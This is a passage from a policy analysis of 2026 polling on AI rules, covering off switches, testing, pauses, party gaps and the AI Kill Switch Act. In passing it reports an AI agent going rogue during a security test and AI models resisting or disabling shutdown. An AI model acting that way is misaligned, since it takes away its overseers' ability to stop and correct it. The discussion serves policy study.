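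| Ban | No superintelligence until safe and publicly supported | Future of Life Institute | Rating; pairings | 69%; 43% | Joint 29th; joint 25th of 33 |
| Slowdown | Slower AI development overall | *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* | Rating | 38% | 18th of 18 |
| General aim | Safety instead of innovation | Lundgren and Tallberg | Choice between packages | 56% | Largest of 3 effects |

The rows with two formats are the most useful because the wording and respondents stay the same. When voters had to choose, shutdown, labels and independent review dropped, and the ban on self-replication rose.

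### Two figures for the off switch

The 77% in the table chose a whole paragraph about human control, and the off switch was only one part of it. The nine-point difference between that figure and the 86% therefore doesn't measure how much a counterargument lowers support for an off switch.

The opposing paragraph doesn't mention an off switch, so someone could choose it and still want one, whereas the 6% who disagreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement rejected the switch itself. The polls also used different samples, taken four months apart. Even with identical wording, a nine-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about five points.

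The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire presented three statements about controlling AI without counterarguments, and between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with them. Eight other questions gave arguments for and against a policy. Support for those policies averaged 65%, ranging from 55% for shared safety standards with other countries to 71% for the bill on safety tests. Part of this gap must come from the policies themselves, since working with foreign governments is more divisive than being able to turn off a machine. Still, none of the eight came within ten points of any of the three statements. A reasonable guess is that support for an off switch would fall to the seventies if respondents first read that it might interrupt services they rely on.

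Pollsters who don't campaign on AI have tended to ask about human control as a goal. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults called it a highly important goal for government, roughly tying it with protecting workers for the largest share. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), smaller majorities said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could call all six goals highly important.

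Loss of control ranks lower among people's fears than control does among proposed rules. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in September which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the *Carnegie California AI Survey*, Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Californian adults which risks concerned them most. Loss of human control came sixth with 56%, behind privacy (72%), fraud, misinformation, cyberattacks and deepfakes. Voters may rank control higher as a rule because it would help against several of these dangers, since a company that can shut down its system can also stop criminals from using it.

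### Limits on systems and duties on companies

Pollsters use the word "principle" both for limits on what an AI system does, such as a ban on pretending to be human, and for rules about how companies behave, such as a duty to describe their products honestly. Strictly speaking, only the limits on systems are fixed behavioural principles. An inspector can check those by testing the system, but may need documents and witnesses to show that a company broke its duty.

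The Future of Life Institute's list contains both kinds:

| Principle | Applies to | Agree | Chosen in pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploiting children's emotional attachment | Companies | 77% | 69% |
| No self-replication or resistance to shutdown | Systems | 76% | 61% |
| No curtailing of liberty, speech or religion | Systems | 74% | 58% |
| AI identifies itself as non-human | Systems | 78% | 53% |
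| Honest claims about AI systems (first asking) | Companies | 83% | 50% |
| No causing addiction through manipulation | Systems | 74% | 48% |
| AI doing the work of doctors, lawyers and similar professionals meets their duties | Systems | 66% | 41% |
| No undue influence over AI regulation | Companies | 72% | 33% |

By a rough sorting, nine of the 33 principles limit AI systems, and voters chose these in 50% of their pairings on average. Four others govern companies' conduct and averaged 54%. That small lead comes entirely from two rules about children, which voters chose in 69% and 65% of pairings. The other two company rules averaged about 42%. Voters seem to care much more about what a principle protects than about who has to obey it.

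In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or other penalties for what their systems do. Seventy per cent supported penalties if a system gave instructions to a terrorist, and the same share did if it persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support was 69% for a system that went rogue and shut down a power plant, 58% for one that caused a major error in a legal case, and 43% for one that gave a student incorrect study help. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against blocking state AI laws, but the institute's interest in regulation can't easily explain why support fell as the harm became less serious.

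None of these pollsters has a separate figure for the principle that AI must never help anyone make a biological weapon. The terrorism question comes closest. The AI Policy Institute included the principle only as part of a package of standards. Among the Californians surveyed by Klaus and colleagues, only 38% listed AI's use for chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest concerns. A rule against such help could still be very popular, because people can support a rule without worrying much about the danger it addresses.

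### Labels, incident reports and alarms

When people rate rules separately, labels and other measures that inform people without stopping anything get the most support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a survey of 1,690 adults, reports that 89% would require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. In California, 83% agreed that companies should tell people what kinds of personal information an automated system used in a decision, such as one about a loan or housing.

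Pollsters have rarely asked about incident reporting. One exception, a Massachusetts poll covered in GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026), asked about a duty to report urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protection for employees who report problems, yearly updates to safety plans and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Support averaged 56% across the nine proposals and was lower among Republicans, but the average doesn't show where the 24-hour rule ranked. That average is well below the support for labels in other surveys, perhaps because specific deadlines and fines put some voters off, or because many were unsure.

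None of the Future of Life Institute's 33 principles sets a general requirement for companies to report incidents. One of the Institute's long statements includes "honest reporting of failures" alongside liability and safety standards, and the principle on professional duties covers reporting that the law already requires of some professions. That principle tied for the lowest agreement in the poll, but it also covers informed consent and duty of care, so its low score may have nothing to do with reporting.

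Related rules have majority support. Toscano and Stone found that 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. In the June poll, 69% supported a federal bill to protect AI workers who report safety risks or legal violations, after reading that it could lead to costly disputes and leaks of company secrets. In California, 79% supported protection for technology workers who speak out about illegal uses of AI. Neither result on worker protection shows how people would rank a rule requiring the company itself to report.

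There is even less evidence on rules that would trigger a halt when danger signs appear. The closest proposal is in Verasight's survey, where 80% favoured giving the federal government power to block an AI system found to pose a risk. That is nine points lower than support for publishing test results in the same survey, a gap too large to be chance. Some respondents apparently wanted to know about danger but did not want the federal government to act on it. The question does not specify who would decide that a system is risky, how serious the risk must be, or whether the government could stop a system already in use.

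That power also differs from the rule that 82% supported in the June poll, under which companies could not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. With an alarm, a company may carry on until evidence of danger appears. To measure support for an alarm, a pollster would need to name both the trigger and the response, such as a compulsory delay to a model's release if a test shows that it can help with a cyberattack.

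### Checks before launch or monitoring afterwards

Support for reviewing AI before release ranges from 59% for government tests in the June poll to 89% for independent review in the Verasight survey. In California, 77% wanted the government to require safety tests and a plan for preventing harm. These questions don't show whether people would prefer review before release to a good system of warnings afterward.

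Fathom asked about a similar choice on child safety. Its respondents were split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster deployment with ongoing monitoring, even though child safety was among their top priorities. Many of them evidently thought that monitoring could protect children well enough, or that the benefits of a faster launch justified the risk.

Review won easily in other surveys, but against weaker alternatives. In the June poll, 68% preferred formal review and 20% preferred a light-touch approach, in which companies would mostly test their own models and the government would step in mainly after problems occurred. No one in the light-touch approach was committed to monitoring for those problems. The Maryland respondents did not have to choose between tests before release and audits afterwards, and large majorities supported both.

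Fathom concludes that Americans want safeguards but would not sacrifice speed, control or American leadership for them. The evidence on speed is mixed, since 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development. The two results may be compatible, because Fathom's faster option included a safeguard, while the Quinnipiac question offered no other safeguard to people who opposed the standards. People also seem more willing to accept burdens on companies, such as the legal risks of accountability, than a loss of national control over AI.

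Some goals have broad support but rank low when people have to set priorities. Fathom's respondents broadly agreed that AI's benefits should be shared, but ranked public AI infrastructure and cheaper access for schools and non-profits well below safety and accountability. Similarly, 67% of the Future of Life Institute's voters agreed with sharing the benefits broadly, but voters chose that principle in only 33% of the pairings that included it.

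### Slowing, pausing and banning

Support for a pause depends heavily on whether people can choose a slowdown instead. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll also offered a slowdown, and 47% chose it, while 30% chose to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated. Evaluating safety is easier than proving it, so this wording should, if anything, have made stopping more attractive. Many of those who chose a slowdown would probably back a pause if asked only about that. CBS News found the same preference for slowing over stopping, even though most Americans in its poll worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

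The Future of Life Institute also gave separate figures for expert-level and superhuman AI. For expert-level systems, 17% said nobody should ever develop them and 40% wanted to halt development until researchers could show they were safe and controllable, a total of 57%. For superhuman systems, the total was 64%. People are somewhat more cautious about more capable AI, which is one reason to expect different answers to questions about "AI" in general and questions about "the most powerful systems".

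Slowing AI down has had the least consistent support of any measure in these surveys. In March 2025, 38% of workers in three states supported it. In the autumn of 2026, 77% of Americans in the Quinnipiac survey wanted to slow down or stop, and 64% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. The workers were an unusual sample, and people who think AI is developing too fast may not support a policy to slow it, but opinion has probably shifted as well. Fortune reports that by October 2026, leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

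### Party, age and country

Two other polls help show which group differences are consistent. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) covers a March survey on regulating AI in general, and Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI. The youngest group in the table is under 30 or under 35, depending on the survey.

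| Question | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Youngest | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | 74% | 94% |
| Bill requiring safety tests | AI Policy Institute | 72% | 72% | 46% | 83% |
| Tests before general use | Program for Public Consultation | 81% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Regulating AI in general | Axios | 56% | 61% | 56% | 58% |
| Safety over innovation (strongly agree) | Klaus and colleagues | 60% | 46% | About 50% | 63% |
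| Coordinating with other countries | Fox News | About 60% | About 40% | 49% | 54% |

Democrats and Republicans agree closely on off switches and safety tests. They differ more on how far to put safety ahead of innovation, on international coordination and on the pace of development. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans say development is too fast. Even when total support is similar, its strength can differ by party. In California, 86% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans supported protection for whistleblowers, but 71% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans supported it strongly.

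The options a poll offers can change the apparent size of a party gap. When Fox News offered only coordination or independence, about six in ten Republicans chose independence. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, 49% of Republicans were in favour and 33% were opposed. Gallup let people choose between working with a large group of allies, a small group or nobody, and 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone. Gallup asked about developing AI rather than regulating it, so the questions aren't equivalent, but the small-group option probably attracted people who would have chosen independence if they had only two options.

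Age differences are much less consistent. Older voters were far more supportive of safety tests in the June poll, slightly less supportive in the Maryland poll, and held almost the same views on regulation as younger voters in the Vanderbilt survey. Concern about AI doesn't vary consistently with age either. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But the AP-NORC poll found more concern about the speed of development among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. Young people may dislike the pace of AI and also distrust some of the proposed remedies. Differences in who joins each panel could explain just as much of the inconsistency.

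Few surveys report differences by race. In California, 62% of White respondents strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, compared with 47% of Hispanic and 43% of Black respondents. These figures leave out people who agreed less strongly, so they don't show that the groups disagree about the aim.

Nearly all the evidence on off switches, labels and bans comes from the United States. The seven-country experiment tested broader choices, but its results suggest that other countries may not rank specific rules in the same order. Lundgren and Tallberg found that general support for regulating AI was lowest in South Africa and India. Support was highest in China, where the preference for safety over innovation was weakest, so people can want strong regulation without wanting it to slow technological progress.

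Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may give more weight to economic growth, and that people in Brazil and South Africa may be more open to rules written by firms because they doubt that their governments can regulate complex technology. Across the seven countries, support for regulation rose with age, education, income and knowledge of AI. Gender, political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

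### What survives a change of method

The most dependable result is that most respondents want some regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* covers an earlier poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 73% chose mandatory safety measures and 7% chose no regulation. The mandatory option was stricter than the one in June 2026 because it also required companies to get a government board's approval before release. Respondents also preferred a ban to no rules, as they did in June. The same pollster produced both results, so the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey is useful additional evidence. Only 5% of its respondents wanted companies to develop expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

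Human control, as a general aim, also stays near the top when the method changes. It ranked joint second when voters rated 33 principles, first when they chose between them, and joint first among the government goals in the AP-NORC poll. An off switch ranks near the top less consistently. Nearly everyone accepts it, but when voters had to choose, they put several other principles level with or ahead of it.

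Labels came first when workers rated 18 policies but joint tenth when voters chose between principles. A ban consistently ranks between standards and no regulation, but support for it can change by 40 points or more depending on the alternative offered.

The evidence doesn't show whether the public would rank shutdown above fixed principles. Voters rated shutdown seven points higher than the ban on self-replication but chose the two almost equally often. The ban also includes a rule against resisting shutdown, so the two overlap. None of these pollsters asked people to choose among shutdown, a simple ban on helping to make biological weapons, and a warning that forces a company to stop.

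## How rankings should inform policy design

Elections give legislators little information about which AI rules voters want, because people choose a candidate for many reasons. Surveys can provide some of that information. The weight they deserve depends on the kind of decision the legislator is making.

### Reasons to follow the public

One reason to consider public rankings is that people who will live with a technology should have a say in how governments control it. But answering a poll is a weak form of consent, since respondents never have to defend their answers or turn them into a law. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, also argues that voters elect officials partly to judge what is in voters' long-term interests. Both points are fair, but an official who departs from a large and steady majority still owes voters an explanation.

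Compliance is another reason to consider public rankings. Sargent and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it on gene technology, which found that trust in institutions affects whether people accept a new technology and obey the rules for it. This matters less for AI because many of the proposed rules bind only a few companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Those companies will respond to fines and inspections regardless of public opinion. Public cooperation matters more for rules that ordinary people must follow, such as labelling deepfakes, and for rules that could interrupt services they use.

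Supporters also argue that popular rules last longer, because a new government has less reason to repeal something its own voters like. But public support for regulation did not save President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Surveys already showed majorities for regulation when he issued it, yet President Trump campaigned on repealing it and then did so, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A president can revoke an order alone, but repealing a statute takes votes in Congress, so broad support probably protects a rule mainly after legislators have written it into law.

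### Reasons for caution

Critics have long suspected that many survey respondents form an opinion only when asked for one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, so many people changed sides that Converse concluded only a minority held a settled view and most were answering almost at random.

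Random answers can't produce a lopsided result, however. If some respondents toss a mental coin between two answers, about half of them will land on the losing side. The share answering at random, $r$, can therefore be at most about twice the losing side's share, $m$:

$$r \le 2m$$

Only 6% of respondents in the June poll disagreed with the off switch, so at most about 12% could have been choosing at random between agreeing and disagreeing. In the Maryland survey, 20% opposed testing before release, so at most 40% could have been answering at random. But shutdown lost 40% of its pairings in the Future of Life Institute's poll, so up to 80% of those choices could have been random. Converse's objection therefore barely weakens the finding that people want an off switch, but it greatly weakens any claim about its exact rank.

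This calculation assumes that made-up answers split evenly. They may lean towards "agree", or towards whatever was praised in the previous question, in which case the limit is too low. Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, replied to Converse in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the apparent instability. If he was right, AI pollsters could reduce it by writing better questions.

The majorities don't seem to depend on ignorance of the details, since briefing the Maryland respondents apparently made little difference. This weakens the related objection that voters know too little about AI to choose rules for it. Airline passengers can also reasonably insist on safe aircraft without knowing how to inspect an engine, though they would be less useful in deciding how often to inspect it.

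Politicians may also notice that people can support a rule without basing their vote on it. This helps predict politicians' behaviour but is a poor argument for how they should act. When an issue rarely decides elections, companies with a direct interest in it can have more influence, so polls are one of the few ways for everyone else's preferences to reach a legislature. Voters' priorities can also change. The Center for American Progress observes that distrust of AI increasingly takes the form of anger at data centres, which are local and easy to campaign against.

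Polls that don't state a policy's costs are a more serious problem. An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The prospect of China taking the lead could weaken this support, though rapid development remained a minority position. Pollsters can address this problem by stating the costs in their questions, and several have done so.

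Sponsors choose which items a poll lists, and that choice limits even an honest poll. The AI Policy Institute's undated article *AI Policies Under the Microscope* assessed proposed laws against seven goals and cited poll majorities for each. The goals included making powerful AI harder to release and preventing superintelligence, but none rewarded a bill for keeping costs down or giving more people access to AI. Sponsors with other aims can publish their own lists, and an open process such as Polis lets participants add what the organisers left out. A critic of a list should still be able to name a missing item that would plausibly change the result.

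The same article shows that people can support a goal more than a means of reaching it. By 65% to 22%, respondents thought it more important to keep AI away from "bad actors" than to provide its benefits to everyone. One way to keep AI from bad actors is to stop companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, because anyone can copy and modify published weights. Only 47% opposed letting companies publish them, and 23% were in favour. A legislator who took the 65% as support for the restriction would have overestimated that support by 18 points.

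### What agreement on an off switch leaves open

People who support a "guaranteed off switch" are endorsing a goal, and the AI Kill Switch Act shows how many further decisions a law requires. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test.

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Someone who agrees that people should be able to stop AI may not want a cabinet member to decide when.

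The bill must also define an emergency. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that officials could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. AI systems do unintended things every day, so the scope of this power depends heavily on what counts as "risky". Descriptions of the bill also differ on when officials could act. Lieu's office refers to systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware refers to a deployed model that *causes* it. The first wording would let officials act on a warning instead of having to wait for the damage, as the second would require.

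A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. Orders would also affect customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of how businesses that depend on a model would keep operating if the government stopped it. The bill allows milder steps, such as throttling, which might keep a hospital's software running slowly instead of cutting it off.

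None of this guarantees that a kill switch would work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to "maintain a technical capability" for shutdown, but engineers may not be able to build one just because the law requires it. TechTarget, a publisher for technology managers, warns that developers might find a kill switch hard to build. The switch would be least reliable for downloaded copies and for models that resist shutdown.

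### Whom the public would trust

Most pollsters ask what the rules should be but not who would apply them. In their RAND survey, Sargent and colleagues asked about the institutions. Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities, on a ten-point scale. Forty-eight per cent gave the top score and 78% gave at least 6.

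Respondents no longer agreed when asked who should "manage and operate" such systems. They could pick the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer, followed by partnerships, while the US government and private firms each had moderate support.

The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could also mean distrust of everyone on RAND's list, because people who wanted no oversight had a separate option. Some respondents may have wanted a body that wasn't listed, such as independent experts. Tech Policy Press mentions another survey in which Americans trusted independent experts over both the federal government and industry to handle safeguards for AI.

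Sargent and colleagues also estimated how people's other views were related to their choice of institution. Their model estimates the odds of picking each institution over "none of the above", holding age, income, sex and opinions on American and Chinese leadership fixed. For a multinational partnership, the coefficient on the importance of monitoring is 0.208, so each extra point of importance multiplies the odds by $e^{0.208} \approx 1.23$. Someone who rated monitoring at 10 instead of 5 would have odds about 2.8 times as high. The same five-point difference multiplies the odds by about 1.7 for the US government and 0.6 for private firms, and makes no clear difference for a public-private partnership.

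People who care most about oversight are therefore the least inclined to leave it to companies. A law that let each company decide when to use its own off switch would disappoint many of the people who wanted the law. If a test showed that a model could help with a cyberattack, a rule that only required the company to consider the finding would probably not satisfy them either, because the company has a financial reason to play down the result.

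The survey supports shared control more clearly than it supports giving any particular party the power to shut down AI. "Manage and operate" describes running an AI system, which is different from ordering someone else to stop it. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would run the systems and the government would give the order to stop them. That division resembles a public-private partnership, and legislators could strengthen it by having warnings sent to independent experts as well as to the department that gives the order.

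A multinational switch would be harder to create. In the same survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Many Americans might like an international partnership in general but object if it shut down an American model that a Chinese rival could replace.

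### What specialists thought in 2023

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) is an earlier study of how specialists rate similar rules, conducted in November and December 2023. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, invited AI experts, diplomats, lawyers, futurists and ethicists to join a real-time Delphi, a survey in which people can read each other's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. The 229 people who answered at least one question rated 41 possible requirements for non-military AGI, which the study defined as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as people or better.

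The published figures are the shares of respondents who rated a requirement 9 or 10 out of 10. The most similar public polling figures are the shares who strongly agreed with principles in the Future of Life Institute's poll.

| Subject | Voters, 2026: strongly agree | The Millennium Project, 2023: 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People can shut the system down | 69% | 70% |
| The system can't resist or disable shutdown | 62% | 75% |
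| Labels on AI output | 61% | 60% |
| Review or proof of safety beforehand | 55% | 57% |

The close match is partly coincidental, because the scales and wording differ and the voters' statement on resisting shutdown also covered self-replication and weapons. Still, the match suggests that the public's priorities aren't unusual. Four of the specialists' nine highest-rated requirements were about off switches. A rule that AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person, came second with 74%.

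Specialists differed most from voters in wanting an off switch that the system can't disable, perhaps because the study told them to imagine AI that rewrites its own code. Their comments also covered dangers the public polls left out. One participant pointed out that people could trigger a switch by mistake or attackers could use it, and suggested turning off parts of a system instead of the whole. Monitoring for early signs of superintelligence, the study's closest equivalent to an alarm, had 59%.

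The specialists also supported specific means less strongly than goals. Only 47% gave unannounced inspections a 9 or 10, and 29% gave that score to software inside each system that would allow continuous auditing. They did not agree on who should be in charge, either. No more than 51% rated any of the five models of global governance they were asked about as highly effective.

These figures shouldn't take precedence over the public's. The participants were volunteers, and three-quarters of those who gave their gender were men. The study collected 2,109 answers, including written comments, so if each rating counts as one answer, the average item had fewer than 50 ratings. Participants rated each item separately and, like voters, could call everything vital. The comments are probably more useful than the percentages, because they show what could go wrong with a popular rule.

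### Public opinion and policy in 2026

Pre-release review is formally voluntary in the United States, although about three times as many voters in the June poll preferred required review as preferred voluntary review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order also rules out using its section on the framework to create a compulsory licence.

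Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model more widely only after officials approved. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules.

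The administration finalised the framework in August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would exempt lower-cost open models. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not published the framework. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

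The government thus promised less control than most voters want, then exercised more than it had promised. Some voters may welcome that, since most people in the Verasight survey would let the federal government block a risky system. But the survey question covered only a power to act on risk, with no secret criteria or quarrel between the government and the company. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June intervention "arbitrary" and suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to one president holding the power alone. It imagines an administration giving early access to its own party's national committee and refusing it to the other party's. It wants Congress to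 allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review.

The dispute over state laws is more about timing. Voters in the June poll tended to favour state rules until Congress passes its own. A bipartisan House draft would bar certain state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would override state laws but offer stronger federal protections in return, imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

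The Senate draft fits the voters' position better because it would replace state rules with substantial federal ones. But respondents chose between levels of government without seeing what either would enact. A Coloradan who cares about unfair hiring software might object to losing state rules in exchange for a federal power to block dangerous models, since that power would not address bias in hiring.

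The EU already has a law, the AI Act, but the regulation that added its ban on AI-made sexual images also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the "stop" button in Article 14. Some of these duties now start on 2 December 2027 and others on 2 August 2028. Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety over innovation in the seven-country experiment, and the Danes and Dutch in AlgoSoc's survey wanted regulation for high-risk systems in particular. The delay seems to conflict with those views, though none of these respondents had to say when the rules should start. Someone who supports a rule might accept a year or two of delay if companies and inspectors needed the time to agree on workable standards.

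Legislators in both places have moved faster to ban sexual deepfakes than to set duties for high-risk or very powerful systems. Sexual deepfakes have obvious victims, and banning them has few respectable opponents and little effect on how companies build their main products. The duties impose costs on large firms to prevent harms that are often uncertain, so popularity alone does less to get them passed.

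### Testing one rule

A legislator can run several checks on a popular rule before relying on its rank. Mandatory safety testing before release is a good example because pollsters have studied it in different ways.

1. **Does support survive a counterargument?** It does. Large majorities backed testing in both the Maryland survey and the June poll after reading arguments on each side.
2. **Does it hold across parties?** Yes, in both polls. Support across age groups is less certain, because the two polls disagree about younger adults.
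3. **Does it survive once costs are named?** Mostly. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Many people want AI to slow down anyway, so losing ground to China is a harder test. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters still chose stricter rules in April 2026, though Republicans were less willing than others. That fits a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), in which 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it important for the country to lead in AI. Both cost questions were about strict rules in general, so support for testing itself could be somewhat higher or lower.
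4. **Would people trust whoever runs it?** This is the weakest point so far. Younger voters in the June poll were lukewarm about government review, and RAND's respondents had no clear favourite. The Maryland proposal allowed either the government or an independent body to run the tests, which may have helped it.
5. **Can engineers do it?** Partly. The executive order assumes that officials can measure a model's cyber abilities. Nobody can yet test for safety in general, and one specialist in the Millennium Project's study called the word too vague and proposed starting with a few "red lines", such as self-replication and advice on bioweapons. The tests also need secure surroundings. OpenAI's rogue agent was undergoing a security test, and TechRepublic reports that the incident involved a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

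These results favour a narrower law than the poll questions described. It would require independent testing for a few named dangers and leave enforcement to the government. It would not require companies to prove that a model is safe, because they can't.

Some of these tests matter more than others. A rule that engineers can't carry out will fail however popular it is, while one that divides the parties may still be right, though its supporters will have to persuade more people. The off switch has broad support, but pollsters haven't tested that support against a specific cost, and the switch may not work on the most capable systems. A legislator could reasonably require companies to be able to cut off the models they host now, fund research on stopping systems that resist, and avoid promising that a shutdown will always work.

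### Decisions a ranking can inform

Rankings are most useful for setting an agenda. Suppose human control stays near the top under several methods, while sharing the benefits of AI drops in the rankings when people have to choose between proposals. A committee with time for one hearing then has some reason to use it for human control. A difference of one or two places wouldn't justify that choice, because chance or the order of the questions could reverse it.

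Polls can also show where a popular rule needs a safeguard. For example, many Maryland respondents found the idea of requiring a judge's approval persuasive, so drafters could add that requirement to a disclosure rule and probably lose few supporters. The distrust among respondents to RAND's survey is a reason to divide control of an off switch and to publish each order to use it.

Drafters need evidence other than public rankings to set the numbers in a law. Respondents who want "the most powerful" systems covered have not said whether the revenue threshold should be $100 million or $500 million, or whether government access should last 30 days or 90. Those choices depend on how long tests take and which companies can do serious harm. For fixed principles, drafters must also define the terms, since voters often agree on vague wording.

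A ranking is an even poorer guide in an emergency. An official deciding whether to shut down a model needs to know what it is doing, who depends on it and whether a smaller step would be enough. Legislators can use public opinion beforehand to decide who that official should be and whether a court should review a shutdown order afterwards. They should also protect people whom a majority might overlook, such as patients whose care depends on the model, even if no survey ranks that protection highly.
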